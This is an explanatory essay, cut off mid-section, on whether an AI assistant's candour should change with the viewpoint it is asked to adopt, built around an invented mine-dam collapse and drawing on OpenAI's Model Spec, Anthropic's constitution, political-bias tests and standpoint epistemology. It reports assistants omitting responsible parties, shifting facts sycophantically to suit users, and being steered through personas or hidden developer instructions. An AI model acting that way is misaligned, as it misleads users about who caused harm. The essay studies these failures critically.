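# Should an AI assistant's candour depend on whose perspective it is asked to adopt?

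## What it means to ask an assistant for someone's viewpoint

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of human writing how text tends to continue. People ask these assistants about accidents, layoffs, wars and family quarrels. A user who asks plainly gets the default answer, the one the assistant gives in its own voice. A user can also ask for the viewpoint of somebody in the story, such as a person the event hurt. That second answer sometimes mentions damage that the default answer left out, or names whoever let the damage happen. It is not obvious whether this difference is a fault, partly because "asking for a viewpoint" covers several quite different requests.

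### An invented dam collapse

In this invented case, a dam holding back a mine's waste collapses and destroys 40 homes. An inquiry finds that the mine's operator skipped two of three required inspections, and that the regulator extended the operator's licence anyway. It is disputed whether the managers knew of a crack in the dam.

Suppose a user gives an assistant these facts and asks who is responsible. The sample answers below are invented too. They illustrate differences that can arise and are not test results. In its own voice, the assistant might write:

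> The collapse of the waste dam destroyed 40 homes. An inquiry found shortcomings in inspection and oversight at the site. It remains unclear whether managers knew of a crack.

Speaking as a resident, it might write:

> We lost 40 homes and everything in them, and I no longer have neighbours. The company had to inspect that dam three times and did it once. The regulator gave it a longer licence anyway, and the managers knew about the crack.

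As the mine manager:

> What happened to those households is awful. We were operating under a licence that the regulator had chosen to extend. None of us knew about any crack.

And as the regulator:

> The collapse destroyed 40 homes. The operator had a duty to inspect the dam but skipped two of three inspections. We extended the licence in line with our procedures.

The default answer mentions one harm, the loss of the homes, and no responsible party. A responsible party is a person or body whose act or omission contributed to the harm and who can be held to account for it. The phrase about shortcomings is true, but it leaves out that a company skipped inspections and that a public body extended its licence anyway. The resident's answer includes both facts. It also adds harms outside the inquiry's findings, the lost belongings and the lost neighbours, which are plausible for any place that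 loses 40 homes but are not confirmed by the stated facts. It presents the crack as settled, though that is the one point still in dispute.

The manager's answer settles the same dispute the other way. It names only the regulator, reduces the harm to "what happened", and omits the skipped inspections. The regulator's answer is exact about the operator and mentions the regulator's own licence decision, but adds an excuse that the facts don't support. So none of the four answers is simply the truthful one. The resident is the person harmed here, and the resident's answer comes closest to the inquiry's findings on who did what, but it goes beyond them on what the managers knew.

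### Candour, substance and manner

The assistant could have improved on its default answer without borrowing anybody's viewpoint:

> The collapse destroyed 40 homes. The operator skipped two of its three required inspections, and the regulator extended its licence anyway. Whether managers knew of a crack is still in dispute.

This version is candid. Candour means stating the harms and responsibilities that the evidence supports, plainly and without being pressed. The resident's line about the crack is blunt but not candid, because it claims more than the evidence shows. An assistant that mentions the regulator only when the user asks for the third time is not candid either, even if everything it said was accurate.

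OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the heading of honesty, it tells the assistant not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth, which it calls "lying by omission". Candour is a related but somewhat stricter standard, because it applies whether or not the omission was deliberate. Intent would often be hard to establish with a language model.

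The substance of an answer is the facts, harms and responsibilities it states, and the degree of confidence with which it states them. Its manner is its tone, order, emphasis and vocabulary, which can change while the substance stays the same. An assistant might begin with the homes for a resident and with the inspections for an engineer, and still give both the same account. Replacing "whether managers knew is in dispute" with "managers knew" is a small edit, but it changes the substance because it raises the degree of confidence.

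Manner is hardest to separate from content when answers differ in emphasis. An answer might mention the licence extension in a subordinate clause of its ninth paragraph, where few people will notice it. OpenAI lists selective emphasis, along with concealment of relevant facts, among the ways an assistant could steer a user towards an agenda. A workable test is whether careful readers of two versions would report the same parties, the same acts and the same doubt about the crack. If they would, the versions differ only in manner.

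The user's question also mixes fact with moral judgement. It is a fact that the operator skipped inspections, but dividing the blame between operator and regulator is partly a moral judgement. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, an assistant was generally supposed to answer moral questions by giving relevant context without taking a stance. An assistant can decline to apportion blame, but it still owes the user a plain account of who did what. The default answer about the dam left out both that account and any judgement of blame.

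### Five requests that are easy to confuse

Someone who wants to know about the dam could make any of the five requests below, and each involves a resident. The answers differ in whose claims they contain.

| What the user does | Example | Whose claims the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Says who they are | "I lived below the dam. Who is responsible?" | The assistant's |
| Tells the story in the first or third person | "The collapse took my house", or "The collapse took a resident's house" | The assistant's |
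| Asks the assistant to consider a position | "Consider the residents' position. Who is responsible?" | The assistant's |
| Asks for a report | "What would a resident say about who is responsible?" | A resident's, as the assistant estimates them |
| Asks the assistant to speak as someone | "You are a resident. Who is responsible?" | The character's |

A viewpoint prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular person or group, or from their position. A user who mentions having lived below the dam has not given such an instruction, but the detail may still matter to a useful reply, since a former resident may need to know about compensation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of the document on October 29, 2026. Under its guidance on such details, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should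 use what it knows about the user to adjust its reply, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request.

When users describe themselves, the risk is sycophancy, or shifting an answer toward what the user seems to want or believe without new evidence. If the assistant tells a resident that the crack is a certainty and a manager that it is a rumour, it has changed the substance of its answer to suit its audience. The 2025 *Model Spec* ruled this out for objective questions, stating that the factual parts of a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

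A user may also choose a viewpoint without noticing, by describing a dispute in the first or third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite each one. The rewrites included a first-person account ending "Am I at fault?" and a third-person account that called the narrator "the main person". Four models from 2024 and 2025 then judged who was to blame, and these rewrites changed their verdicts about a quarter of the time, against 7.5% for trivial edits such as a change in the weather. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite mostly removed the forum's jargon, and some of the apparent effect of viewpoint is therefore an effect of genre.

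When a user asks the assistant to consider the residents' position, the assistant keeps its own voice and remains answerable for every claim. If thinking about the residents draws attention to the licence extension, that fact belongs in the answer because it is a finding of the inquiry, regardless of whose position brought it to mind. The wording of such requests can affect how models judge. *CLASH* (2025), which tests how models judge high-stakes dilemmas from several people's perspectives, uses the third person by default, on the reasoning that people commonly use models to support their own decisions. The models did worse when the questions were in the first person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which studies how models judge whether an argument has changed a mind, found that models resisted persuasion more when they judged as observers than when they judged in the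 first person.

Reporting someone's view and speaking as that person can produce nearly the same words. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) separates the two in its experiments on personas, which are characters or identities that a model is instructed to speak as. "You are a Hispanic woman" is an instruction to respond as the person, while "Think of a Hispanic woman" is an instruction to respond about her. A third format is an interview in which the interviewee has already stated her gender and the model continues from there.

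In the dam example, "Many residents would say the managers knew" is a claim about residents, and it can be true even if the managers knew nothing. "The managers knew", spoken in character, lacks that attribution, so the user has to remember that a character is talking. The change of person may also affect how bad the event appears. In some of the models that *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) examined, a distressing situation came across as less unpleasant and less unfair from an observer's perspective than in the first person.

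Real prompts often mix these requests. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) told models either to "Imagine that you are the narrator of the following moral dilemma" or to imagine being the narrator's opponent, then collected their moral judgements of the case. The judgements moved toward whichever side the prompt had assigned. But such prompts leave unclear whether a judgement is the model's considered opinion after taking a position into account or an answer given in character, and the two call for different standards.

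### Why the same facts can get different answers

Developers make an assistant in two broad stages. First they train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. To predict well, the model has to recognise what kind of text it is continuing. People who have lost their homes tend to name companies and officials, while companies responding to an accident tend to offer sympathy and mention their licence. The wording of a prompt is therefore a clue to what comes next, even when the facts in it are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make the same point about the disputes they studied, noting that a colloquial first-person account and a formal third-person one may contain the same moral facts but resemble very different parts of the training text.

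In the second stage, developers turn this general predictor into an assistant. OpenAI explains that its models can continue any text, but are trained further on conversations to play one participant, the assistant. *Alignment*, the web page of the Anthropic research team that works on Claude's behaviour, likewise describes an effort to implement an ideal "assistant" persona. The assistant's own voice is thus also a product of training, shaped partly by *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it intends Claude to have.

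Much of this second stage relies on human preferences. People, or models standing in for them, compare several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The preferred answer to a plain question about a disaster may well be measured and slow to accuse, while the preferred answer to a request to speak as a resident may be vivid and angry. Each comparison covers only one prompt, so the basic procedure doesn't check that the two answers agree about the regulator. Preference training can also reward whatever pleases at first reading. The October 2026 *Model Spec*, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" falls short in the cases where people most need its abilities.

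Training need not give a model a frank opinion about the dam that it hides by default and reveals when it plays the resident. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) offers the game of 20 questions as an analogy. A human player picks an object at the start and keeps to it, whereas a model playing the same part never settles on an object and just generates answers that fit the ones already given. Similarly, a dialogue agent keeps a range of possible characters open, and each turn of the conversation narrows the range. On this account, the default answer and the resident's answer are continuations from different starting points, and neither is more truly the model's opinion than the other. The paper notes that this description is not meant to imply that the model contains explicit representations of these characters.

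Answers also vary by chance, because assistants usually pick their words with some randomness. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the same model an unaltered dispute three times, the three verdicts were not all the same in 4 to 13% of cases, depending on the model. A single pair of conflicting answers about the dam would prove little. Even if the difference persisted over many repetitions, it could mean either that the default answer left out something the evidence supports or that the persona answer included stock material from other disasters.

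### Four views of the difference

On one view, the substance should be the same from every viewpoint. A resident and a manager may sound different, but the skipped inspections, the extended licence and the doubt about the crack should appear whenever someone asks who is responsible. A second view draws on standpoint epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how social position affects what people can know. On this view, the assistant should start from the people harmed, because an apparently neutral account can miss what they are well placed to notice. On a third view, the resident's answer is a performance in which both sides understand that the statements are not the assistant's own claims, so differing from the default answer is not in itself a fault. On a fourth, the assistant should work through several viewpoints before it replies, check the points each one raises against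 the evidence, and use the result to correct a single answer in its own voice.

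## The case for the same substance from every viewpoint

The view that the substance of an assistant's answers should stay the same from every viewpoint draws on an idea much older than AI, that a fair account shouldn't depend on the speaker's perspective.

### Smith and Nagel on impartial judgement

The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith gave a famous version of this idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, where he compared moral judgement to eyesight. From a desk by the window, a huge landscape of woods and mountains seems no larger than the window, and people learn to correct for this by imagining how things would look from elsewhere. Smith thought they correct for self-interest in the same way. To weigh their own interests against a stranger's, they have to take the view of a third person with no particular tie to either of them, whom Smith called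 the impartial spectator.

Smith's spectator imagines being in the sufferer's place and shares the sufferer's resentment as far as the injury warrants it. An impartial account of the dam would therefore give full weight to the loss of 40 homes and blame the operator for the missed inspections, but it would not adopt the resident's certainty about what the managers knew.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel treated objectivity as a matter of degree in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). A view is more objective the less it depends on the make-up and position of the person who holds it. A person becomes more objective by stepping back from a view and forming a new picture of the world that includes both the old view and the person who held it. Someone who steps back from both the resident's view and the manager's can see why each feels sure about the crack, and that feeling sure does not make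 either of them right.

Nagel thought this method had limits, because a description from no particular position leaves out what an experience is like for the person who has it. A neutral report can state that people lost their neighbours without conveying what that is like. Someone who wants the substance to stay the same can accept this and let the resident's voice convey the experience, provided that the facts do not change.

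Smith and Nagel were writing about how people should judge. A rule for how an assistant should answer needs some further argument.

### Honesty

Suppose the assistant, speaking as a resident, writes that the regulator extended the licence of a company that had skipped inspections. The user supplied both facts in the prompt, and the assistant also had them when it gave its default answer, which left the claim out. One of the two answers needs correcting. If the facts support the claim, the default answer should have included it, because the user plainly asked who was responsible and got a poorer picture of the collapse without it. If they don't, the assistant has made an unsupported accusation in the resident's name.

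The fact that a model can say something as a resident doesn't show that it had grounds to say it unasked, though a shorter version of the argument assumes it does. The assistant can also say, as the manager, that nobody knew about the crack, and it has no grounds for that. A language model may produce a sentence only because it suits the character. So the argument works for claims that the evidence supports, and someone has to check which those are. The evidence supports the licence extension but not the managers' knowledge of the crack. The lost neighbours are somewhere in between, since they are likely but the stated facts don't mention them.

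The argument shows that the default answer lacks candour, which is enough to make it a fault, but it doesn't show that the assistant lied. A witness to a road accident may remember a second car only when a lawyer asks what the cyclist could have seen. The witness should then amend the first statement because it was incomplete, but the omission doesn't prove that the witness was hiding the car.

One reason to hold an assistant to a stricter standard than a human witness is that it answers many more people. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's view that Claude's position and influence differ from any human's in ways that make honesty "even more crucial". While a vague witness misleads one court, an assistant that habitually writes "shortcomings in oversight" where it could name a regulator repeats the omission for everyone who asks a similar question.

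### Fairness between users

Suppose two people ask the same assistant about the dam. One is a journalist who has used such tools for years and asks the question from the perspectives of a resident, a manager and an inspector. The other lost a house and asks one plain question. Only the journalist learns that the regulator extended the licence, though the homeowner needs that fact at least as much, perhaps for a compensation claim. The journalist learned it only by using a prompting trick, and the homeowner can't know that the trick would help, because a reader can't see what an answer leaves out.

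OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at the company, said that users shouldn't have to engineer their prompts carefully just to stop the model from agreeing with them, according to *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, a news report on an earlier edition of the *Model Spec*. Jang was discussing flattery, but the same reasoning applies to omission, because people who know how the model behaves can work around either problem but other users can't.

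A fair objection is that people who are good at asking questions learn more everywhere. An experienced researcher gets more out of an archive than a first-time visitor, and nobody calls the archive unjust. This objection seems right for extras, such as a comparison with dam law in other countries. It is less convincing for the licence extension, which is part of the answer to the homeowner's question.

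The fairness argument has a bigger gap, though, because it requires the two users to get the same substance but doesn't require that substance to be any good. A developer could satisfy it by making the resident persona as vague as the default answer, so that the journalist and the homeowner both read about "shortcomings". Philosophers call this levelling down. Only the honesty argument rules it out, because it requires answers to match the evidence as well as each other.

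### Predictability

Suppose a housing charity uses an assistant to summarise inquiry reports and hires an auditor to check it. The auditor asks one question, without specifying a viewpoint, about each of 1,000 reports and finds that 3% of the answers omit a responsible party. If the substance of the answers doesn't vary with viewpoint, 3% is a reasonable estimate for the whole charity, including staff who ask "from the tenant's side". Otherwise, the figure applies only to the question as the auditor asked it. Testing 20 viewpoints on the same reports would take 20,000 answers and still miss any other viewpoints that staff use.

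OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* justifies default rules partly on the grounds that, although a model could in theory work out from general principles how to handle each request, doing so would make its behaviour harder for people to predict. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI also argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey on the basis of its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level". Keeping the facts constant across viewpoints requires much less of that kind of adjudication than ranking the viewpoints, so that the resident's account outweighs the manager's or the reverse.

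Still, predictability is only a weak reason to give the same facts from every viewpoint, because people can rely on answers that vary in a way they understand. If every user knew that an answer in character was fiction, the auditor could test the default answers and ignore the rest. Auditors and users need a stable rule, and "the facts never change" is one of several candidates. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to explain it to someone who later finds the answer without the prompt.

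### Resistance to steering

If the viewpoint an assistant is asked to adopt can change the substance of its answer, users can get the conclusion they want by choosing the viewpoint. A press officer at the mine might ask for the manager's perspective, get a paragraph about a valid licence and an unforeseeable crack, and circulate it as an AI's conclusions from the inquiry. A campaigner could do the same with the resident's accusation about the crack. Neither would have to tell the assistant anything false. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote disputes with a different narrator and style, the change often altered who was judged to be at fault, which suggests that a user can change the conclusion without meaning to.

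The person who chooses the viewpoint may not be the person who reads the answer. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can give the model standing instructions that their users never see. In one example in the 2025 *Model Spec*, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model is supposed to answer "No" and argue for that position. OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction, but it generally allows developers this freedom, subject to its policies against intentional deception. If a mining company set up a help page in the same way, former residents could receive the manager's account of the collapse and mistake it for the assistant's own.

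People also steer assistants towards their own side of a story, often without trying. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a conversation about a relationship, the model usually hears from only one party. A rule that the facts must stay the same from every viewpoint would not supply the partner's version, but it would stop the model from treating the user's guesses about the partner as established.

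One objection is that adults may ask for a one-sided account if they want one, as a debater preparing for a round does. The steering argument is weak in that case because the debater knows what the request was, but it is strong when the answer reaches people who don't, as with the press officer's circular and the company's help page.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2026 edition of the *Model Spec* organises OpenAI's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Most of the detailed style rules are gone, and the model is now supposed to adapt its style to what people prefer. The requirement to be objective is firmer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core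 Values* (2026), the model may adopt a perspective if a user or developer openly requests one, but not because it guesses that doing so would please them. Constantin (2026) likewise writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

OpenAI does address viewpoint prompts, at least in general terms. A former resident who merely mentions living below the dam should get the objective account, while someone who writes "answer as a resident" can get the resident's. The rule covers when the model may adopt a perspective, but not whether it must still mention the licence extension when speaking as the regulator or express doubt about the crack when speaking as a resident.

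The worked examples in the 2025 edition, which Mowshowitz judges philosophically and practically similar to the old one, support different answers. Asked for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write one, but the approved answer keeps the central harm in view by opening with a statement that Stalin's regime was responsible for the deaths of millions. The approved answer about affirmative action has no such reminder. In a third example, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides, and the model agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. Framing mostly affects manner, but the example doesn't show whether the model would still mention an inconvenient fact ten messages later.

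The levels of authority in the 2025 edition add a complication, because users could override some rules only by explicit instruction, while context alone could override weaker ones, which OpenAI called guidelines. The rules against lying and sycophancy belonged to the stronger group, but the rule on expressing uncertainty was a guideline. On a literal reading, "You are a resident" might therefore be enough for the model to drop the words "it is disputed whether", though not to deceive a user who expects the truth. The constancy view rejects this ranking because the degree of confidence is part of the substance, and the resident and the manager both go wrong in how they express uncertainty.

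OpenAI was firmer about evasive answers. Where there is no real moral ambiguity, the 2025 edition calls for a straightforward reply without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". It also ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The default answer about the dam is roughly a hedged right answer, and naming the operator and the regulator could move it up the ranking. The resident's line about the crack risks being a confident wrong answer, which ranks last.

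The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules, but it makes similar demands. Anthropic wants Claude to share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. The constitution rules out white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through selective framing or technically true statements. The phrase "shortcomings in inspection and oversight" is technically true, so it would break that rule only if Claude meant it to mislead.

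Anthropic also leaves room for tact. Its summary of the constitution mentions the need to balance honesty with compassion, and in the constitution it asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but it should not mislead people or be deliberately vague. This is close to the distinction between substance and manner. If Claude were told that a house is gone and its owner is grieving, it could leave the inspection record until the second paragraph, but it couldn't be vague about the record's contents.

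On political and moral controversies, the constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on both sides of a dispute. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. In the dam example, Claude should speak plainly about the inspections, be more reserved about how to divide the blame, and avoid flattery and sycophancy on both.

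Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI singles out the viewpoint of a person harmed in its honesty rules. Anthropic applies its rules to sincere assertions and exempts role-play and commissioned arguments, and OpenAI makes a similar allowance where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth. These exemptions leave many cases unsettled, since a user who asks for a resident's account of a real disaster may well expect it to be accurate. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so the text is a more reliable guide to the company's intentions than to its models' behaviour.

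### How the companies test for even-handedness

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025, the closest thing to an official check on whether a model treats different sides alike. Fortune (2025) linked the timing of Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against what it called "woke AI". Anthropic said it wanted Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". It conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

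In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic used paired prompts, which make the same kind of request about the same topic from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model answers both prompts, and a second model compares the answers. If one side gets three developed paragraphs and the other gets a short list of caveats, the pair fails. The accompanying technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explains that Anthropic varied the prompts by task and topic to cover the various ways people ask for help with politics.

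*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test that varies the slant of a question. For each topic, OpenAI wrote versions ranging from neutral to emotionally charged, some leaning liberal and some conservative. A grading model then scored each answer between 0 and 1 for several kinds of bias.

| | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, across 9 kinds of task | About 500 prompts on 100 topics |
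| What varies | The side that the request favours | The slant and emotional charge of the question |
| What the grader looks for | Equal quality for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals | Stating political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, refusals |
| Main grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Main result | Even-handed in 94% and 95% of pairs for two Claude models, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5, 66% for Llama 4 | Bias scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models than for their predecessors |

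OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. The test prompts are more informative. The models stayed close to neutral when the question was neutral or mildly slanted, and showed more bias when it was emotionally charged, with strongly worded liberal prompts having the largest effect. This is some evidence for the steering worry, because the wording of the question affected how biased the answer was.

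An even-handedness score reveals little about the content of a model's answers, because a model can argue both sides equally well while rarely mentioning the opposing view in either answer. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within one percentage point of each other on even-handedness, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28%.

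Anthropic repeated part of its test on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader, and GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer appeared helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request. The levelling-down problem can therefore affect the measurement too, because some graders may count a bland answer as even-handed.

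Both tests vary the political side, whereas the dam case varies a person's relation to a harm, so neither compares a default answer with one from an affected person's viewpoint. A pair of essays in Anthropic's test could also pass for being equally well argued even if the essay for the residents left out the doubt about the crack and the essay for the operator left out the skipped inspections. A test of constant substance would have to check whether particular facts appear in both essays. Tests that swap the country in an otherwise identical story come closer, because the facts stay the same while the parties change.

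The 2025 results are also dated, because both companies have since replaced the models tested. The tests concentrate on politics in the United States. Their designs are now more useful than the ranking they produced.

### Relevance and the person asking

The main objection to constancy is that no answer can include everything. An inquiry report might run to 600 pages, so a three-sentence reply has to select from it, and good selection depends on who wants to know and why. A homeowner needs to know whom to claim against, an engineer how the crack spread, and a doctor what was in the mud. The same three sentences would serve at least two of them badly. On this objection, a viewpoint prompt usefully signals what matters to the user, and the resident's answer differs from the default answer because it meets a different need.

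Much of this is true, so the constancy view needs to be stated more carefully. It can allow answers to differ in emphasis, detail and which facts they include, depending on the user. But it can still require that answers never contradict each other, so if one says the managers knew about the crack, another can't say they didn't. It can also require the assistant to express the same confidence in the same claim each time and, when two users ask the same question, to give both of them whatever is needed to answer it.

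The reply to the engineer might have two paragraphs on drainage and one sentence on the licence. The reply to the homeowner might open with the regulator's decision and add the deadline for claims. If the engineer then asks who was responsible, the assistant should name both the operator and the regulator, as it did for the homeowner. It can leave the licence out of its answer to the doctor's question about the mud without misleading anyone. OpenAI's standard for lying by omission helps distinguish these cases, since it covers only material omissions.

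The objection still has some force, because what is material can depend on the reader. The reply works best for responsibility, since an inquiry names a limited number of parties and acts. A single sentence can cover both an operator that skipped inspections and a regulator that renewed its licence anyway. But no inquiry will have listed every harm. Beyond the 40 homes, there may be lost neighbours, ruined wells, children afraid of rain and a town that nobody will insure. Which of these an assistant mentions depends on the perspective it starts from. A rule that keeps claims constant can stop the assistant from denying or exaggerating a harm, but it doesn't help if the harm never comes up.

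## The case for starting from the people harmed

Standpoint epistemology studies how social position affects knowledge, and much of it concerns why some harms are never mentioned. Its founders wrote about factories, kitchens and universities, but their arguments are the most developed reasons to think the resident's answer about the dam might correct the default answer.

### From factory work to housework

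The idea goes back to the German philosopher Hegel, who argued in the early 19th century that the relation between master and slave makes more sense from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács made a similar argument about industrial workers. In their view, factory owners can keep their illusions about how the economy runs, but workers can't because their survival depends on understanding it.

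Nancy Hartsock, an American political theorist, extended the argument to women in a 1983 chapter called "The Feminist Standpoint". She argued that if two groups live in fundamentally opposed material conditions, their views of society will be opposed too, and the rulers' view will be "partial and perverse". *The self-undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a critical post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, recalls an example Hartsock took from a novel. A woman washing a toilet used by three males decides that such work keeps women in touch with necessity and saves them from men's absurd schemes. The insight comes from the cleaning, so a single father too poor to hire help would have it, while a wealthy woman who pays others to clean would not.

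Hartsock didn't think the work was enough by itself. The wrongs of an economic system aren't obvious even to its victims, who have to organise and think together before they can see them. In this tradition, a standpoint is a critical understanding of a social order, worked out from a position within it, so someone can occupy the position for a lifetime without reaching the standpoint. Writers in several disciplines took up the idea. Many of them also began with women's experience of work, especially caring for others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*.

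### Strong objectivity

Sandra Harding, an American philosopher of science, asked why openly feminist research had found errors that supposedly neutral research had missed. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she attributes this to a gap in scientific method. Repeating an experiment with several teams lets scientists find and remove values that differ between the teams, because those values make the results differ, but it doesn't reveal values that every team shares. If everyone qualified to check a result comes from the same few social groups, their shared assumptions remain in the findings.

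Harding's remedy is "strong objectivity". Scientists should study themselves and their communities as critically as they study their subject, and start from the lives of people those communities have marginalised. In an example Harding takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women looked after bodies and houses, which freed men in the ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women did this, the less it looked like work. Someone who starts from those women's days will ask why the job fell to them and how that affects the economy and the state, questions that someone who starts from the men's days probably won't ask.

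Harding says that starting from marginalised lives is necessary for maximising objectivity but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers take their questions from those lives, but may find the answers by studying the people who make policy. For example, a resident's situation raises the question of why anyone let the mine keep that dam above 40 homes. The answer may be in the regulator's files, which the resident has never seen.

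Harding's point about repeated experiments also applies to the companies' tests of even-handedness. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade part of its test, the two graders disagreed about Llama 4, which showed that their standards differed. If both had favoured official phrasing, they would have agreed, and the comparison would not have exposed that shared bias.

### The outsider within

For much of the 20th century, many Black women in the United States worked as servants in white households, where they saw the family's private life up close but could never belong to the family. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls this position the "outsider within". *Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) describes how another sociologist, Judith Rollins, spent six months as a domestic worker for her research. One day, as Rollins ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she weren't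 there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing.

Collins thought Black women who had become sociologists were in a similar position. They noticed omissions, such as findings about white men that researchers applied to everybody, or feminist generalisations about "women" that left unclear which women were meant. They also noticed distortions, such as theories that attributed Black women's poverty to low ambition. These seemed implausible to scholars who had faced discrimination themselves and knew that their mothers and grandmothers had too.

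Collins argues that Black women outside the universities might recognise these faults but lack the professional authority to challenge them. Established sociologists are badly placed to notice the faults because they produced them. The people best placed to notice and challenge them have mastered the discipline and still trust their own experience. A rough equivalent in the dam case would be a resident who had once worked in the mine's inspection office. Collins also accepts that a Black women's standpoint may be unclear to Black women themselves, and she gives Black women intellectuals the task of clarifying it.

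### Three claims and their limits

The philosopher Alison Wylie rejects two ideas that these writers are often accused of holding: that members of an oppressed group all think alike, and that they know better simply because they belong to it. Her restatement of the theory in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) leaves out both ideas and contains three claims.

Standpoint theory makes three claims. The first is that knowledge is socially situated. People's place in a system of power affects their work, the people they deal with and the concepts they have for describing their lives, all of which shape and limit what they know. The second is that people achieve a standpoint by working out, critically and usually together, how their position affects what they and others know. The third is that some positions give an advantage on some questions. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, call this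 the most controversial part, because it means that a position can produce a better perspective and not merely a different one. Wylie later restated the theory in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, where she describes the difference that position makes as contingent and specific to a problem or domain.

Wylie illustrates the advantage with Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche is a Black domestic worker in a rich white family's summer house. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there. She also cleans up after them, takes out their rubbish and checks her suspicions with a friend who hears news from other people's servants. She works out what happened before the authorities do because she has more evidence and more ways to test it. Wylie can therefore explain Blanche's advantage by ordinary standards, such as fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory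 power, without appealing to a special kind of truth.

The same standards show the limits of this advantage. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who points out that oppressed people may know their daily treatment in great detail but lack the education or information to explain its causes. For example, workers in a Mexican border factory know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of them, but may not know why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia.

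In the dam case, this suggests trusting residents more about harm than about blame. They know what the collapse destroyed, whether anyone warned them and how the company answered their complaints, but they may not know who signed the licence extension or what the managers knew about the crack. The invented resident's answer is likewise more reliable on the losses than on the crack.

The theory also doesn't fully match the prompt, because standpoint theorists write about lasting hierarchies, whereas an affected person is anyone who bears the harm under discussion. This includes a banker with a weekend house below the dam. Anyone applying the theory to a disaster has to show in each case that the harm fell on people who already had less power, for instance that the company built the dam above people who had little say in the matter. That may often be true.

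### Who is believed, and who has the words

Being well placed to know something helps little if nobody listens. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways people are wronged specifically as knowers.

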